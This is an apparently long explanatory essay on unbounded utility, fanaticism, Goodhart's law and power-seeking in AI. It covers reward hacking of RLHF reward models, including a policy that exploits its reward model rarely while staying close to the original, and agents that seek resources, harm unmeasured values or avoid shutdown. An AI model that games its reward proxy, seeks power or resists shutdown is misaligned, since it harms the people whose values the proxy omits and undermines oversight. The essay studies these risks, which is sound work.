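Lin owns a St. Petersburg ticket. A stranger across town offers to swap it for a ticket to a second, independent game and to add $100. The trip costs $50, so she sets out. When she arrives, she learns that the second ticket has just paid $16. Her own ticket is still worth more to her than $116, or any other finite sum, so she goes home without trading. She would have done the same whatever the second ticket had paid. By following her preferences at each step, she was certain to end up $50 worse off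 than if she had stayed home.

Russell and Isaacs think sure losses like this are among the best reasons to accept the ordinary, finite axiom. If so, they are nearly as good a reason to accept the infinite axiom, since the argument doesn't depend on the number of outcomes. One can reject the argument by denying that a person's choices at different times must be consistent, but that weakens the case for the finite axiom just as much.

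Beckstead and Thomas's argument doesn't assume expected utility. They imagine somebody on their deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives a hundred years with probability 0.999<sup>2</sup>, and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and cuts the probability by only 0.1 percent. After 50,000 trades, the ticket offers 10<sup>50,000</sup> years, with a probability of less than 1 in 10<sup>21</sup>.

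Every theory implies one of three responses to the devil's trades. The first is to refuse some trade, because at some point no prize, however large, makes up for a tiny drop in probability. Theories that imply this are called timid, and those that imply accepting every trade are called reckless. The third response is to deny that "better than" carries over along a chain, so that the last ticket could be worse than the first even though every single trade was an improvement.

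Beckstead and Thomas then show that recklessness leads back to the St. Petersburg paradox. A reckless agent always has some prize x<sub>1</sub> such that a 1/2 chance of it beats x<sub>0</sub> for sure, some x<sub>2</sub> such that a 1/4 chance of it beats x<sub>1</sub> for sure, and so on. A single gamble can combine all these chances. For every n, it is at least as good as the 1/2<sup>n</sup> chance of x<sub>n</sub> alone, which is better than x<sub>n−1</sub>. The gamble is therefore better than every prize it could yield. Any reckless rule for weighing risks has this problem, not just expected utility.

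### Why a contradiction is worse than an unwelcome conclusion

A person can accept every trade the devil offers and insist that the last one was wise. Most people dislike that conclusion, but it could still be true, just as stars collapse even though Eddington disliked the idea. The claim that L is better than L can't be true, whatever the world is like and whatever anyone prefers, so we have to reject at least one of the assumptions, though the proof doesn't show which.

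It also applies only to lotteries with infinitely many outcomes. An agent with unbounded utility that faces only lotteries with finitely many outcomes satisfies every axiom of von Neumann and Morgenstern. In Norton's terms, the shortened games have a limit property, since their values rise as 1, 2, 3 and so on without end, but the limit system, the full game, has no value consistent with the agent's other preferences.

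An argument about AI that assumes an agent with consistent preferences over all possible gambles and no limit on utility therefore assumes something impossible. An agent that takes enormous finite risks for enormous finite prizes is perfectly possible, at least in logic, and the contradiction gives no reassurance about it. (Whether capable AI systems come close to maximizing expected utility at all is an empirical matter.)

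### A bet that doubles everything

The next case is a bet with two outcomes rather than an infinite lottery. It doubles your utility with probability 0.51 and otherwise takes it all away. Most people would turn down the same bet for money because a second fortune adds less to a life than the first, but a doubling of utility already accounts for that.

One round multiplies the expected stake by 0.51 × 2 = 1.02, so a maximizer of expected utility accepts. If it wins, it faces the same choice with a larger stake and accepts again.

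| Rounds | Expected stake, starting from 1 | Chance of having anything left | Stake if anything is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.02 | 51 percent | 2 |
| 10 | 1.22 | 1 in 840 | 1,024 |
| 100 | 7.2 | 6 in 10<sup>30</sup> | 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup> |
| 1,000 | 400 million | 4 in 10<sup>293</sup> | 10<sup>301</sup> |

About three quarters of players have lost everything after two rounds. After 100 rounds the average result is 7.2 times the starting stake, but no player's result is close to that. Each player is almost certain to have lost everything, and the average is high only because it includes a prize so improbable that no real group of players would be large enough to contain a winner.

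As the number of rounds increases, the expected stake grows without bound, while the chance of ruin approaches 1. Somebody who played forever would be certain to end up with nothing, so never stopping has an expected value of zero and is the worst plan. There is also no best plan, because stopping after any given number of rounds has a lower expected value than stopping one round later.

Each row of the table is correct, and so is the maximizer's arithmetic, but the growing average doesn't predict what will happen to the player. If the bet describes an AI system that keeps risking everything for more, we should expect the system to fail very soon. If other people's lives are part of the stake, they would be lost too.

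### What each repair costs

The most direct fix is to cap utility, above and below. If no outcome can be worth more than 1, prizes can't keep doubling in value, as both proofs require. Beckstead and Thomas show a problem with this fix using two options that depend on a coin flip. Heads brings 10<sup>10</sup> years of happy life in the first option and 10<sup>80</sup> in the second. Tails brings an hour of misery in the first and an hour and one second in the second. If the utility of 10<sup>10</sup> happy years is already very close to the cap, the agent has to choose the first option, giving up a 50 percent chance of nearly 10<sup>80</sup> more happy years to avoid a 50 percent chance of one more second of misery. A cap on badness seems even harder to defend, since it isn't obvious that an extra year of suffering matters less when many others came before it.

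A cap also makes decisions depend on things nobody can affect. In a utopia, for example, historians might be unable to completely rule out that the past was secretly horrible. If the past was as good as the records suggest, utility is already near the cap, and helping everyone alive adds almost nothing. If the past was horrible, utility is far below the cap, and helping people can add much more. An agent with capped utility may therefore choose a plan that helps only a few people, and only if the past was horrible, over one that almost certainly helps everyone.

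Russell and Isaacs point out that preferences can be consistent without a cap on utility, as long as there is no endless list of gambles in which each is at least twice as good as the last. An agent can therefore be consistent without being moderate. In their example, Maggie considers a trip to the aquarium infinitely better than a trip to the park, so she would give up a certain trip to the park for a one-in-a-trillion chance of the aquarium. Her preferences still pass every test in the paper, because the list stops at the aquarium.

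A second repair keeps unbounded utility and restricts the gambles. The agent considers only lotteries with finitely many outcomes, or only those whose expected utility is finite. This removes the contradiction, but excluding the other lotteries is hard to justify, because the agent would have to be certain that it will never face one. Any option that includes even a one-in-a-billion chance of a St. Petersburg game has infinite expected utility, since a billionth of infinity is still infinity.

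The infinite energy predicted for a hot oven disappeared from the theory once physicists knew that energy comes in units. In decision theory, a real limit on value removes the infinity only if the agent is certain of the limit. A gambler who is 99.9999 percent sure that the universe can hold only a limited amount of value must still include the other 0.0001 percent in the calculation, and that is enough to make the expected utility infinite.

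Expected utility stays finite only if probabilities shrink fast enough as the prizes grow. AIXI's preference for short programs doesn't guarantee this, because a slightly longer program can describe a vastly larger number, so utilities can grow much faster than probabilities shrink. A theorist can add a penalty by hand that makes a hypothesis less probable in proportion to how much is at stake, but the agent would then have to disbelieve some well-supported claims just because the stakes are high.

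In a letter of 1714, Daniel's cousin Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested a third repair, treating very small probabilities as zero. In its simple form, this rule gives verdicts that depend on how finely one describes the outcomes. Ten more years of happy life might have a probability of 1/2, but each exact way of spending them has a tiny probability, and the agent can't ignore them all. Beckstead and Thomas therefore work out a better version, which ignores the extreme ends of the range of outcomes except to break ties. This version still has a threshold. If a chance of creating 10<sup>80</sup> good lives falls just below it, that chance is no better than a very slightly larger chance, just above it, of creating one.

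Another problem is that, in the doubling bet, the repair prevents ruin only if the agent evaluates the whole series rather than each bet separately. With a threshold of one in a million, a plan to play 21 rounds looks worthless, because the chance of surviving them all is about 7 in 10 million. But an agent that decides one round at a time always sees a 51 percent chance of surviving the next round, so it always plays.

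Finally, one can keep the utilities and the gambles and give up dominance for infinite lotteries. This blocks the proofs, and the principle is a technical one that perhaps nobody should have expected to extend from finite lotteries to infinite ones. But the result is Lin's wasted trip. Kosonen's *Expected Value Fanaticism* describes a version in which an agent pays $50 to keep a gamble it already owns and could have kept for free. It pays because it knows that it would otherwise learn the result, be disappointed whatever the result was, and pay $100 for a new gamble.

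These problems are less serious for an engineer, who can choose an artificial agent's utility function. A cap does little harm if the agent's task is to run a warehouse. The objections about distant galaxies and secret histories matter more to a philosopher who wants to know what is really valuable, because the philosopher can't choose the answer.

### The case for accepting extreme gambles

Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) argues that we should accept the extreme conclusion. He defines fanaticism as the claim that, for any modest value and any probability above zero, there is a finite prize so large that getting it with that probability is better than getting the modest value for sure. This is almost the same as what Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness.

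In Wilkinson's example, a donor has $2,000 to give to one of two charities. The first will certainly use the money to prevent one death from malaria. The second does research on computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future, and the donation has a minute chance of leading to infinitely many blissful lives. Expected value favors the research even if that chance is 1 in 10<sup>100</sup>. Wilkinson admits that this goes against his own intuition, but he doesn't think that intuition deserves much trust here. He cites a study in which jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as with a rate of 1 in a million.

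His main arguments don't start from expected value, and the best of them concern remote events. Kosonen's essay contains a short argument of this kind. Suppose the number of happy lives on a distant planet equals the roll of a die with a million faces, numbered 0 to 999,999, and nothing done on Earth affects the roll. A safe option creates one happy life on Earth, so the total is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 1,000,000. A risky option creates 1,000,001 happy lives on Earth if the die shows 0 and none otherwise, so the total is equally likely to be 1,000,001 or any number from 1 to 999,999.

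The two lists are the same except for the last entry, where the risky option is better by one life. So it is hard to deny that the risky option is better overall. Our choice can't affect the distant planet, so the planet should make no difference to it. If we leave the planet out, a one-in-a-million chance of 1,000,001 lives is better than one life for certain. The same argument works for a die with any number of sides, so it leads to fanaticism.

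Somebody who rejects fanaticism must therefore either prefer the worse list or let conditions on a remote planet determine what to do on Earth. Wilkinson makes the same point with ancient Egypt. Some alternatives to fanaticism would require a donor to study how well the Egyptians lived before choosing a charity. Others avoid this but require the donor to rank two options one way while knowing that learning the full facts about the remote past, whatever they were, would reverse the ranking. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, also argues that the intuitions against fanaticism cannot be maintained in full generality.

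The reply is that the principles behind this defense also break down at infinity. Kosonen gives an example with two planets. In the first arrangement, both get the same St. Petersburg prize of 2<sup>n</sup> happy lives. In the second, a coin flip decides which planet gets one life, and the other gets twice the prize minus one. The total is the same in every case. But each planet's possible payoffs are now 1, 3, 7 and so on instead of 2, 4, 8 and so on, with the same probabilities, so each payoff is one life smaller. If each planet's prospects can be ranked without considering the other planet, the second arrangement must be worse, although it always produces the same number of lives.

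Defenders can restrict the principle to remote events that are statistically independent of the choice, which excludes the penny. Wilkinson defends an argument of this kind in a later paper, *Egyptology and Fanaticism*. Kosonen considers the debate inconclusive.

An older objection, which Wilkinson takes from Bradley Monton, is that people live only once and can't wait for a long run in which rare wins make up for frequent losses. Wilkinson answers that the moral quality of the world depends on the choices of countless agents, which together make up a long run. That seems fair for donations, where one failure doesn't affect the other donors. But the answer fails for the doubling bet if the stake is the whole world, because a single loss then ends the series for everyone.

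Accepting fanaticism doesn't lead to a contradiction, because Wilkinson defines it with finite prizes and two-outcome lotteries. But Beckstead and Thomas argue that a fanatic who keeps the other principles has to accept that some gambles are better than any of their possible outcomes. They also show that, on very weak assumptions, a reckless agent prefers any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to any finite reward, so only proof that the infinite reward is impossible would change its mind.

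Russell and Isaacs, who make the best case on the other side, have doubts too. As the philosopher Vann McGee complained, bounded utility implies that, for some future date, you should give up a thousand years of perfect happiness starting then in exchange for a Snickers bar today. Russell and Isaacs find this implausible, and at the end of the paper they admit they are "not sure what to think".

### What a cap leaves in place

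Giving an agent a utility function that can never exceed 1 removes the infinite values and the contradictions. How much of the extreme behavior does it remove?

If a win in the doubling bet still doubles utility but utility can never rise above 1, an agent that already has 0.6 declines, because a 51 percent chance of at most 1 is worth at most 0.51. An agent that has 0.001 keeps accepting until it either loses everything or wins nine times in a row, which brings it to 0.512. The chance of nine wins is about 0.2 percent. So an agent far below its cap gambles almost exactly like one without a cap. Kosonen points out more generally that a very high cap can still lead to choices that look fanatical.

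An agent gets a utility of 1 if its task succeeds and 0 if it fails. Its current plan has a 0.999 chance of success, so its expected utility is already near the maximum. It still prefers a second plan with a 0.9999 chance, because expected utility rises by 0.0009. It prefers a third plan with a 0.99999 chance even more, though the gain over the second is only 0.00009. No plan can improve on the first by more than 0.001.

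Even such small gains can strongly affect what an agent does, because the size of a utility matters only relative to other utilities. Multiplying every utility by a million would not change the agent's choices. A gain of 0.00009 is small only compared with something else the agent could lose, and this agent cares only about success. It will use any amount of electricity, money or other people's time to get from 0.9999 to 0.99999, because none of these appears in its utility function. Whether it would also try to gain power over people depends on the options available in its environment.

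If the designer adds a penalty of 0.002 for the extra resources that the second plan needs, the agent stays with the first. A rule that accepts any plan with at least a 0.999 chance of success would also remove the incentive to improve, but an agent following it is no longer maximizing. In both cases the designer must add something besides the cap.

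## What happens to the true goal when a proxy is optimized without limit?

The agent in the last example had a utility function that described its task correctly. Designers can rarely write such a function, so they give the optimizer a proxy. The effect of greater optimization pressure on the true goal depends on how the proxy differs from that goal, and the results of published theorems range from endless improvement to endless loss.

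### How much of a high score is real

In the simplest model, each candidate, such as a teaching method or a chatbot's answer, has a true value G and a proxy score M = G + X, where X is an error. The optimizer has access only to M. What value of G should we expect from a candidate with a very high M?

Suppose the goal G and the error X are independent and each follows a standard bell curve (a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). If a candidate scores 10, an even split is about 70 billion times likelier than all 10 points coming from the goal or all from the error, because a bell curve makes values that large so rare. The expected value of the goal is therefore 5. For bell curves with other variances, the expected share of a score that comes from the goal is the goal's variance divided by the sum of the two variances. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao,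 Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses this formula as its simplest case of Goodhart's law. If the error has four times the goal's variance, a score of 10 implies an expected goal value of only 2, but a higher score still always means a higher expected goal value.

If the error instead follows a Cauchy distribution, which has a similar hump in the middle but a heavy tail, it exceeds 10 about 3 percent of the time. The goal still follows a bell curve, so it exceeds 5 about once in 3.5 million times. Almost any candidate that scores 10 therefore scores that high because of a large error, and its expected goal value is only about 0.2.

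| Proxy score | Expected goal, bell-curve error | Expected goal, Cauchy error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.02 |

With the Cauchy error, the expected goal peaks at a score between 2 and 3, then falls toward 0, the average without selection. Extreme selection therefore gains almost nothing over picking at random, though it does no worse. Someone who knew both distributions would prefer a candidate scoring 2.5 to one scoring 100. Demski and Garrabrant propose a Bayesian correction for this kind of noise, but warn that it is often too hard to compute and works only if the assumed probabilities are realistic.

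*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves several results for cases where the goal and the proxy's error are independent. When both have power-law tails and the goal's tail is heavier, the correlation between proxy and goal among the top candidates approaches 1, so the proxy becomes more reliable as selection gets stronger. If the error's tail is heavier, that correlation turns negative. When the goal is limited to values between 0 and 1, its expected value rises to a plateau if the error is exponential, but rises and then falls back to its starting value if the error follows a power law.

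The paper draws a strict rule of thumb from the bounded case. A proxy whose correlation with the goal is 0.9 is safe only for picking roughly the top half of candidates, and picking the top 1 percent safely takes a correlation of 0.99995. The rule isn't general, though. In the paper's example with a power-law goal and a heavier-tailed error, trouble starts only when someone selects about the best one in four million.

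### Errors that depend on the goal

In the cases so far, unlimited optimization at worst returns the true goal to where it started. El-Mhamdi and Hoang get a loss that grows without limit by dropping the assumption that the goal and the error are independent.

The goal in their construction is 0 at best and −1 on average. It has no lower limit, but worse values are exponentially rarer. At every value of the goal, the error has a mean of zero and the same small variance, so a check of averages would find nothing wrong. Only the tail of the error changes. For a candidate whose goal is g, the chance that the error lifts its score above a large number m falls roughly as

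$$m^{-\left(3+\frac{1}{1-g}\right)}$$

The exponent is 4 for the best candidates and approaches 3 for the worst. At a score of a million, this gives the worst candidates an advantage of up to a million to one, which outweighs the rarity of many of them. As the required score rises, worse and worse candidates dominate the selection, and the expected value of the true goal goes to minus infinity.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the expected value of the true goal falls without limit as the proxy score m rises, but very slowly, with the square root of the logarithm of m. A rough calculation from their formulas puts the expected goal at about −4 for a score of a million and about −15 for a score of 10<sup>100</sup>. Fewer than one candidate in 10<sup>20</sup> would reach even a million.

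The infinity comes from letting the goal be arbitrarily bad, as El-Mhamdi and Hoang acknowledge in their proof. If the goal could not fall below −20, its expected value would fall only to −20. Unlimited optimization would still select the worst available outcomes, because the error is assumed to have its thickest tail there. That assumption is plausible. For example, a teaching method that leaks the test answers makes scores overstate learning more than any honest method does, and it teaches very little.

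El-Mhamdi and Hoang also ran a small simulation in which everything is finite. A program recommends content, represented by a single number, over 100 rounds, and the user's taste drifts toward whatever the program has already shown. The designer chooses the program's one setting by testing it on a simulated user whose taste drifts much less than it really would. Across 100,000 settings, the test score correlated at 0.8 with real satisfaction, but the setting with the best test score gave a real satisfaction of 986, while the best available was 56,539. Part of this gap comes from the formula for satisfaction, which awards up to 100,000 points per round for an exact match with the user's taste and about 90 percent less if the match is off by 0.01.

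Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, look at dependence more systematically. They first take a goal and an error that follow a joint bell curve, with variances a and b and covariance c. For high scores, the expected goal is close to

$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\,m$$

They conclude that dependence doesn't change the basic outcome when both tails are light, because the goal still grows with the score. This relies on their condition that the goal varies more than the error. Without it, the expected goal can fall as the score rises. If the goal has variance a = 1, the error has variance b = 4 and their covariance is c = −1.5, the formula gives an expected goal of −2.5 at a score of 10, and the expected goal keeps falling without limit at higher scores, even though both tails are light.

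Majka and El-Mhamdi's other example has a goal that averages 1 and cannot fall below 0, with a heavy-tailed error that tends to be large when the goal is close to 0. At a score of m, the expected goal shrinks as (η/m)<sup>b−1</sup>, where η is the smallest possible error and b now measures how fast the tail of the error thins out. With η = 1 and a score of 10, the expected goal is about 0.01 for b = 3 and 0.0001 for b = 5. A lighter tail therefore makes the goal shrink faster, whereas a heavier tail causes the loss when the error is independent of the goal. They chose this link between goal and error to make the point, so the example is not evidence about real proxies, but it shows that measuring the tail of the error is not enough to predict what happens to the goal.

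*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives an even simpler case in a footnote. The goal follows a standard normal distribution. When the goal is between −1 and 1, the error is normal with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, and otherwise the error is zero. The error therefore has light tails and averages zero at every value of the goal. A candidate with no error can score at least 10 only if its goal is at least 10, which has a probability below 1 in 10<sup>23</sup>. A candidate with a goal between −1 and 1 needs an error of 9 or a little more, which happens a few times in a million, so these candidates make up nearly all of the high scorers. If the errors were independent of the goal, the expected goal would grow without bound as the score rose. The paper says that the expected goal here approaches 0. It actually approaches 1, because candidates with a goal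 near 1 need the smallest error to reach a high score, but the paper is right that the expected goal stops growing.

### A penalty for changing too much

Kwa and colleagues were mainly interested in a safeguard that developers use when training chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to predict which answer people prefer. They then train the chatbot to produce answers that this reward model scores highly. The reward model is a proxy, so they subtract a penalty for moving too far from the original chatbot. They measure the distance as KL divergence:

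$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\,\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Here P(x) is the probability that the trained chatbot gives answer x, and Q(x) is the probability before training. The divergence is measured in nats. Instead of training the chatbot, the developer can sample n answers and keep the one with the highest score. This method, called best-of-n, has a divergence of ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 0.19 nats for n = 2.

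Keeping a chatbot close to the original is meant to limit how much it can exploit the reward model. Kwa and colleagues prove that this fails if the original chatbot's rewards have a heavy tail, because some chatbot then has an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small divergence from the original. For example, if the chance of a reward above t is 1/t³, the original gets a reward above a million once in 10<sup>18</sup> answers. Suppose a new chatbot gets one once in 100,000 answers, with the relative probabilities within each group of answers, above and below a million, unchanged. Its average reward is at least 10 higher, but its divergence is only about 0.0003 nats. That is less than a six-hundredth of the divergence produced by drawing two answers from the original and keeping the one with the higher reward.

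If the tail is exponential, so that the chance of a reward above t is e<sup>−t</sup>, the same change requires about 10 nats. Using rarer and larger rewards doesn't reduce this amount, whereas with a heavy tail it reduces the amount toward zero.

A chatbot with this policy behaves like the original 99,999 times out of 100,000 and cheats enormously once. Its average proxy reward is huge, but the average true value of its answers is about the same as before training. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", though the outcome is much milder than the name suggests. The theorem shows only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues think that ordinary training with a penalty would more likely increase both the reward and the divergence, possibly with real improvement. They also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of a true value with no upper limit, the true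 value grows without bound as the penalty weakens.

To find out which case is realistic, they tested two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha, on 30,000 sequences of random tokens (the word fragments that language models read) and 16,000 sequences written by the chatbot Llama 7B-chat. The rewards mostly followed a bell curve, although Starling's results on random text were ambiguous. They also searched for inputs that Starling would overrate. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but Llama was very unlikely to write it. Training Llama to produce it 1 percent of the time would add over 13 nats of divergence from its usual output and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. With the same divergence, a developer could instead choose the best of more than a million ordinary answers. So gaining a large reward with little divergence didn't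 work on these two models, though the search covered a tiny part of more than 10<sup>2000</sup> possible sequences.

Strictly speaking, no such reward model can meet the theorem's condition. As Kwa and colleagues note, a model that reads a limited amount of text has a finite number of possible inputs, so its reward has a maximum and can't have a heavy tail. Similarly, Norton's boiling water has no true jump because the number of molecules is finite. The theorem is still relevant because the exploit above only needs rewards somewhat beyond a million. A reward model that followed the power law well past a million would be almost as easy to exploit as one that followed it forever.

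### The curve that runs to minus infinity

If the errors of reward models have light tails, and independent light-tailed errors are harmless, more optimization should always help. In 2022, Gao and colleagues had found that it doesn't. Human judgments are expensive, so they let a large "gold" reward model stand in for people and treated its scores as the true goal. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and optimized against those. The gold score first rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they fitted

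$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

where RL stands for reinforcement learning and α and β depend on the reward model. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so their decline was gentler.

Kwa and colleagues suspect that the decline comes from dependence between error and true value, since answers that exploit a reward model may also have features that people dislike. Gao and colleagues similarly explained that strong optimization produces answers unlike those in the reward model's training data, where a rule such as "longer is better" stops working. Demski and Garrabrant call this extremal Goodhart and note that the problem may not be visible under weak optimization.

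Both fitted curves go to minus infinity as the divergence grows. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-n curve peaks at 1 when the divergence is 4 nats, which corresponds to about 150 answers. It falls back to 0 at 16 nats, or about 24 million answers. At 100 nats, the predicted value is −15. Gao and colleagues wrote that the β term "results in an unbounded loss of utility" in the limit.

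Best-of-n can't produce that loss from a finite set of answers. As n grows, it comes to pick the answer with the highest proxy score almost every time. That answer may be terrible, but its gold score is fixed, so further sampling can't lower it. The formula's predicted score keeps falling because the formula uses ln n − (n − 1)/n as the distance moved, which keeps growing after the chatbot's behavior has stopped changing. Reinforcement learning can't produce that loss either, since the average score of a mixture of answers can't be lower than the score of the worst answer in it.

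The limit may be very far away, however. The input that Kwa and colleagues found for Starling had a probability of roughly 1 in 10<sup>582</sup> under Llama. No developer will sample that many answers, so finiteness rules out the infinity but doesn't show what the decline will look like in practice.

Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The RL formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, and they say it probably doesn't hold there. They also warned against extrapolating to stronger systems, because their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. More capable models might depart from the curve, and the results could well be worse than it predicts.

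They also tested a KL penalty in their reinforcement learning runs. The penalty made the gold score stop changing sooner, much as ending the training early would, but didn't improve the gold score at any given divergence. They cautioned that this result could depend on their setup.

In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), repeated the experiment with newer models. A reward model with 70 billion parameters played the part of the human judges, and the proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. They varied the number of comparisons used for training, M, from 600 to 300,000. The best gain in gold reward closely followed a straight line in √log M, and their theory extends this to

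$$\text{gain}\;\propto\;\sqrt{\min(\log M,\;K)}$$

where K is the permitted KL divergence. Once K is larger than about log M, more optimization brings no more benefit, and collecting more data helps very slowly. With 500 times as many comparisons, √log M rises by only 40 percent.

The mathematics behind this law includes a case in which the true reward never declines. Aouad and colleagues consider a proxy that makes ideal use of the comparisons and gives any answer outside them an average score. Optimizing this proxy does not favor unfamiliar answers, so the true reward stays on a plateau however large K becomes. A trained reward model does not guarantee this plateau, because it may give an unfamiliar answer a high score by mistake. This suggests that the decline comes from how the proxy scores unfamiliar answers, not from optimization itself.

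Their law describes the height of the peak but not the depth of the decline. They sampled up to 8,192 answers per question (about 8 nats), fewer than Gao and colleagues did. Neither experiment came near the region where the 2022 curves predict enormous losses.

### What the proxy leaves out

A proxy can also fail because it leaves something out, even if it measures everything it includes perfectly. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a world with several attributes that people value and a limit on how much of them can exist at once. A robot maximizes a proxy that includes only some of these attributes. If the robot settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy leaves out must be at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the robot could lower one of them a little more, use the freed resources to raise an attribute the proxy includes, and improve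 its score.

The paper illustrates this with a content recommender that affects advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true goal is the sum of these four attributes, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose the attributes start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16, and the proxy includes only the first two. A path that shifts resources evenly passes through 5, 5, 5 and 5, the best possible state, with a total of 20. The proxy can still rise, so the recommender continues to about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, where the total is 14.1, slightly lower than at the start.

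The loss from 16 to 14.1 is small because the attributes in this example can't fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem allows arbitrarily large losses, but it requires at least one missing attribute that can fall far enough, and trade-offs that eventually lose more value than they gain. Suppose a recommender can gain 10 points of revenue by lowering well-being to −100, or 100 points by lowering it to −10,000. The totals are −90 and −9,900, but the recommender chooses the second option because it counts only revenue.

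A lower limit on every attribute would therefore stop the divergence, and real attributes presumably have such limits. For example, a community can't become less healthy than one that has completely fallen apart. But the robot can still push the attributes missing from the proxy down to their limits. How bad the result is depends on where those limits are, which the theorem doesn't specify.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose constraints that would help more. If the robot must keep every attribute missing from the proxy at its present level, any gain in a suitable proxy is a real gain. But somebody then has to protect many attributes without being able to list them. Alternatively, people can revise the proxy as the world changes. They start with the attributes that currently matter most, let the robot improve those for a while, and then switch to others or turn it off. For this to guarantee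 progress, the robot must not waste resources, change the world faster than people can react, or interfere with their ability to change its objective. In their model, if a robot might destroy a great deal for a trivial gain, the only safe policy is to turn it off immediately.

### Severe losses without an infinity

Some newer models do not assume infinite losses. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which a small error in the proxy is enough to keep an agent from ever reaching the true goal. The agent can reach a valuable goal state by passing through an intermediate state that is useful only as a step. After reaching the goal, it must spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. The proxy is correct except that it gives the intermediate state a twentieth of the goal's reward. Suppose the goal gives a reward of 100 and each attempt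 takes 1,000 steps. Pursuing the goal then averages 0.1 per step, while staying in the intermediate state gives 5 per step, so the agent stays there permanently. The result requires a long delay, but the delay and all the rewards are finite.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) build a more general model in which the true reward always lies between −1 and 1. They contrast a robot controlled by an untrained neural network, which will probably fall over and lie there harmlessly, with a superintelligent robot that maximizes a random reward function. The second robot is much more dangerous because it can rearrange the world to suit an objective that has nothing to do with people. The paper assumes that nearly all possible outcomes are worth about 0 to people and that the present is worth a good deal more. It calls performance catastrophic when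 it falls below a threshold between those two levels.

Under these conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed proxy tends to end up below the threshold, unless the proxy contains an impractically large amount of information about what people want. The reward can't fall below −1, but that does little to help, because losing what people already have is bad enough to be a catastrophe. A follow-up, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), describes this kind of catastrophe as an agent undoing the benefits of past human activity. This is a narrower claim than that extreme optimization of almost any goal would kill everyone.

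Bounding value therefore removes the infinity from the argument but leaves most of the danger. The model still idealizes the agent, which knows exactly how its environment works, finds the best policy for its proxy, and never has its objective revised. Marklund and colleagues prove that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount both avoids the catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes, so their warning is conditional on the agent being very capable and having a fixed objective. The theorem doesn't establish how close a real system can come to this idealized agent before the losses begin, and the experiments on reward models have tested only far weaker systems.

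## Do the results on power-seeking depend on the limit?

The recommender systems and robots in the last section did damage because their objectives left out or mismeasured something people value. If instrumental convergence is right, the objective matters much less, because agents with almost any goal will seek the same means of reaching it.

Omohundro's 2008 list of such means included survival, unchanged desires, self-improvement and resources. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a similar list and added better technology. He called these means convergent because they would raise an agent's chance of achieving a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations, and he inferred that many intelligent agents would pursue them. Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* quotes a passage in which Bostrom considers an agent built only to calculate the digits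 of pi. Bostrom wrote that in many situations this agent would have reason to acquire "an unlimited amount of physical resources" and to eliminate threats to itself.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates three claims needed to get from this idea to a catastrophe: that power would help agents achieve most goals, that agents will therefore pursue it, and that they will pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

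The claim that power would help is plausible, but the other two claims don't follow from it. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow says that a billion dollars might help him pursue his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become a billionaire because he values the time it would take more than the money. An AI system whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to hoard resources, since hoarding would delay the milk. Thorstad adds that he has plenty of uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. So an agent that pursues power to a catastrophic degree must also care very little about what it destroys.

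Joseph Carlsmith explains in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) that the argument relies only on power being useful, so it doesn't assume that machines will inherit a human desire for power.

### Two rooms and an off switch

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) turned part of this argument into mathematics. The agent moves through a finite set of states, and a reward function gives each state a number. In the main example, the agent starts in a hallway, where it can shut down, enter the left room or enter the right room. It can't undo any of these choices. Each room has two corners. In the right room, the agent can stay in either corner or move between them. In the left room, it can stay in only one corner, and if it visits the other, it has to go straight back.

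The agent maximizes its total reward over an endless future, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γ<sup>t</sup>, where γ is the discount rate. A reward ten steps away counts for 35 percent of its full value when γ = 0.9 and 90 percent when γ = 0.99, so a higher rate makes the agent more patient. At γ = 1, totals would be infinite, so Turner and colleagues compare average rewards per step.

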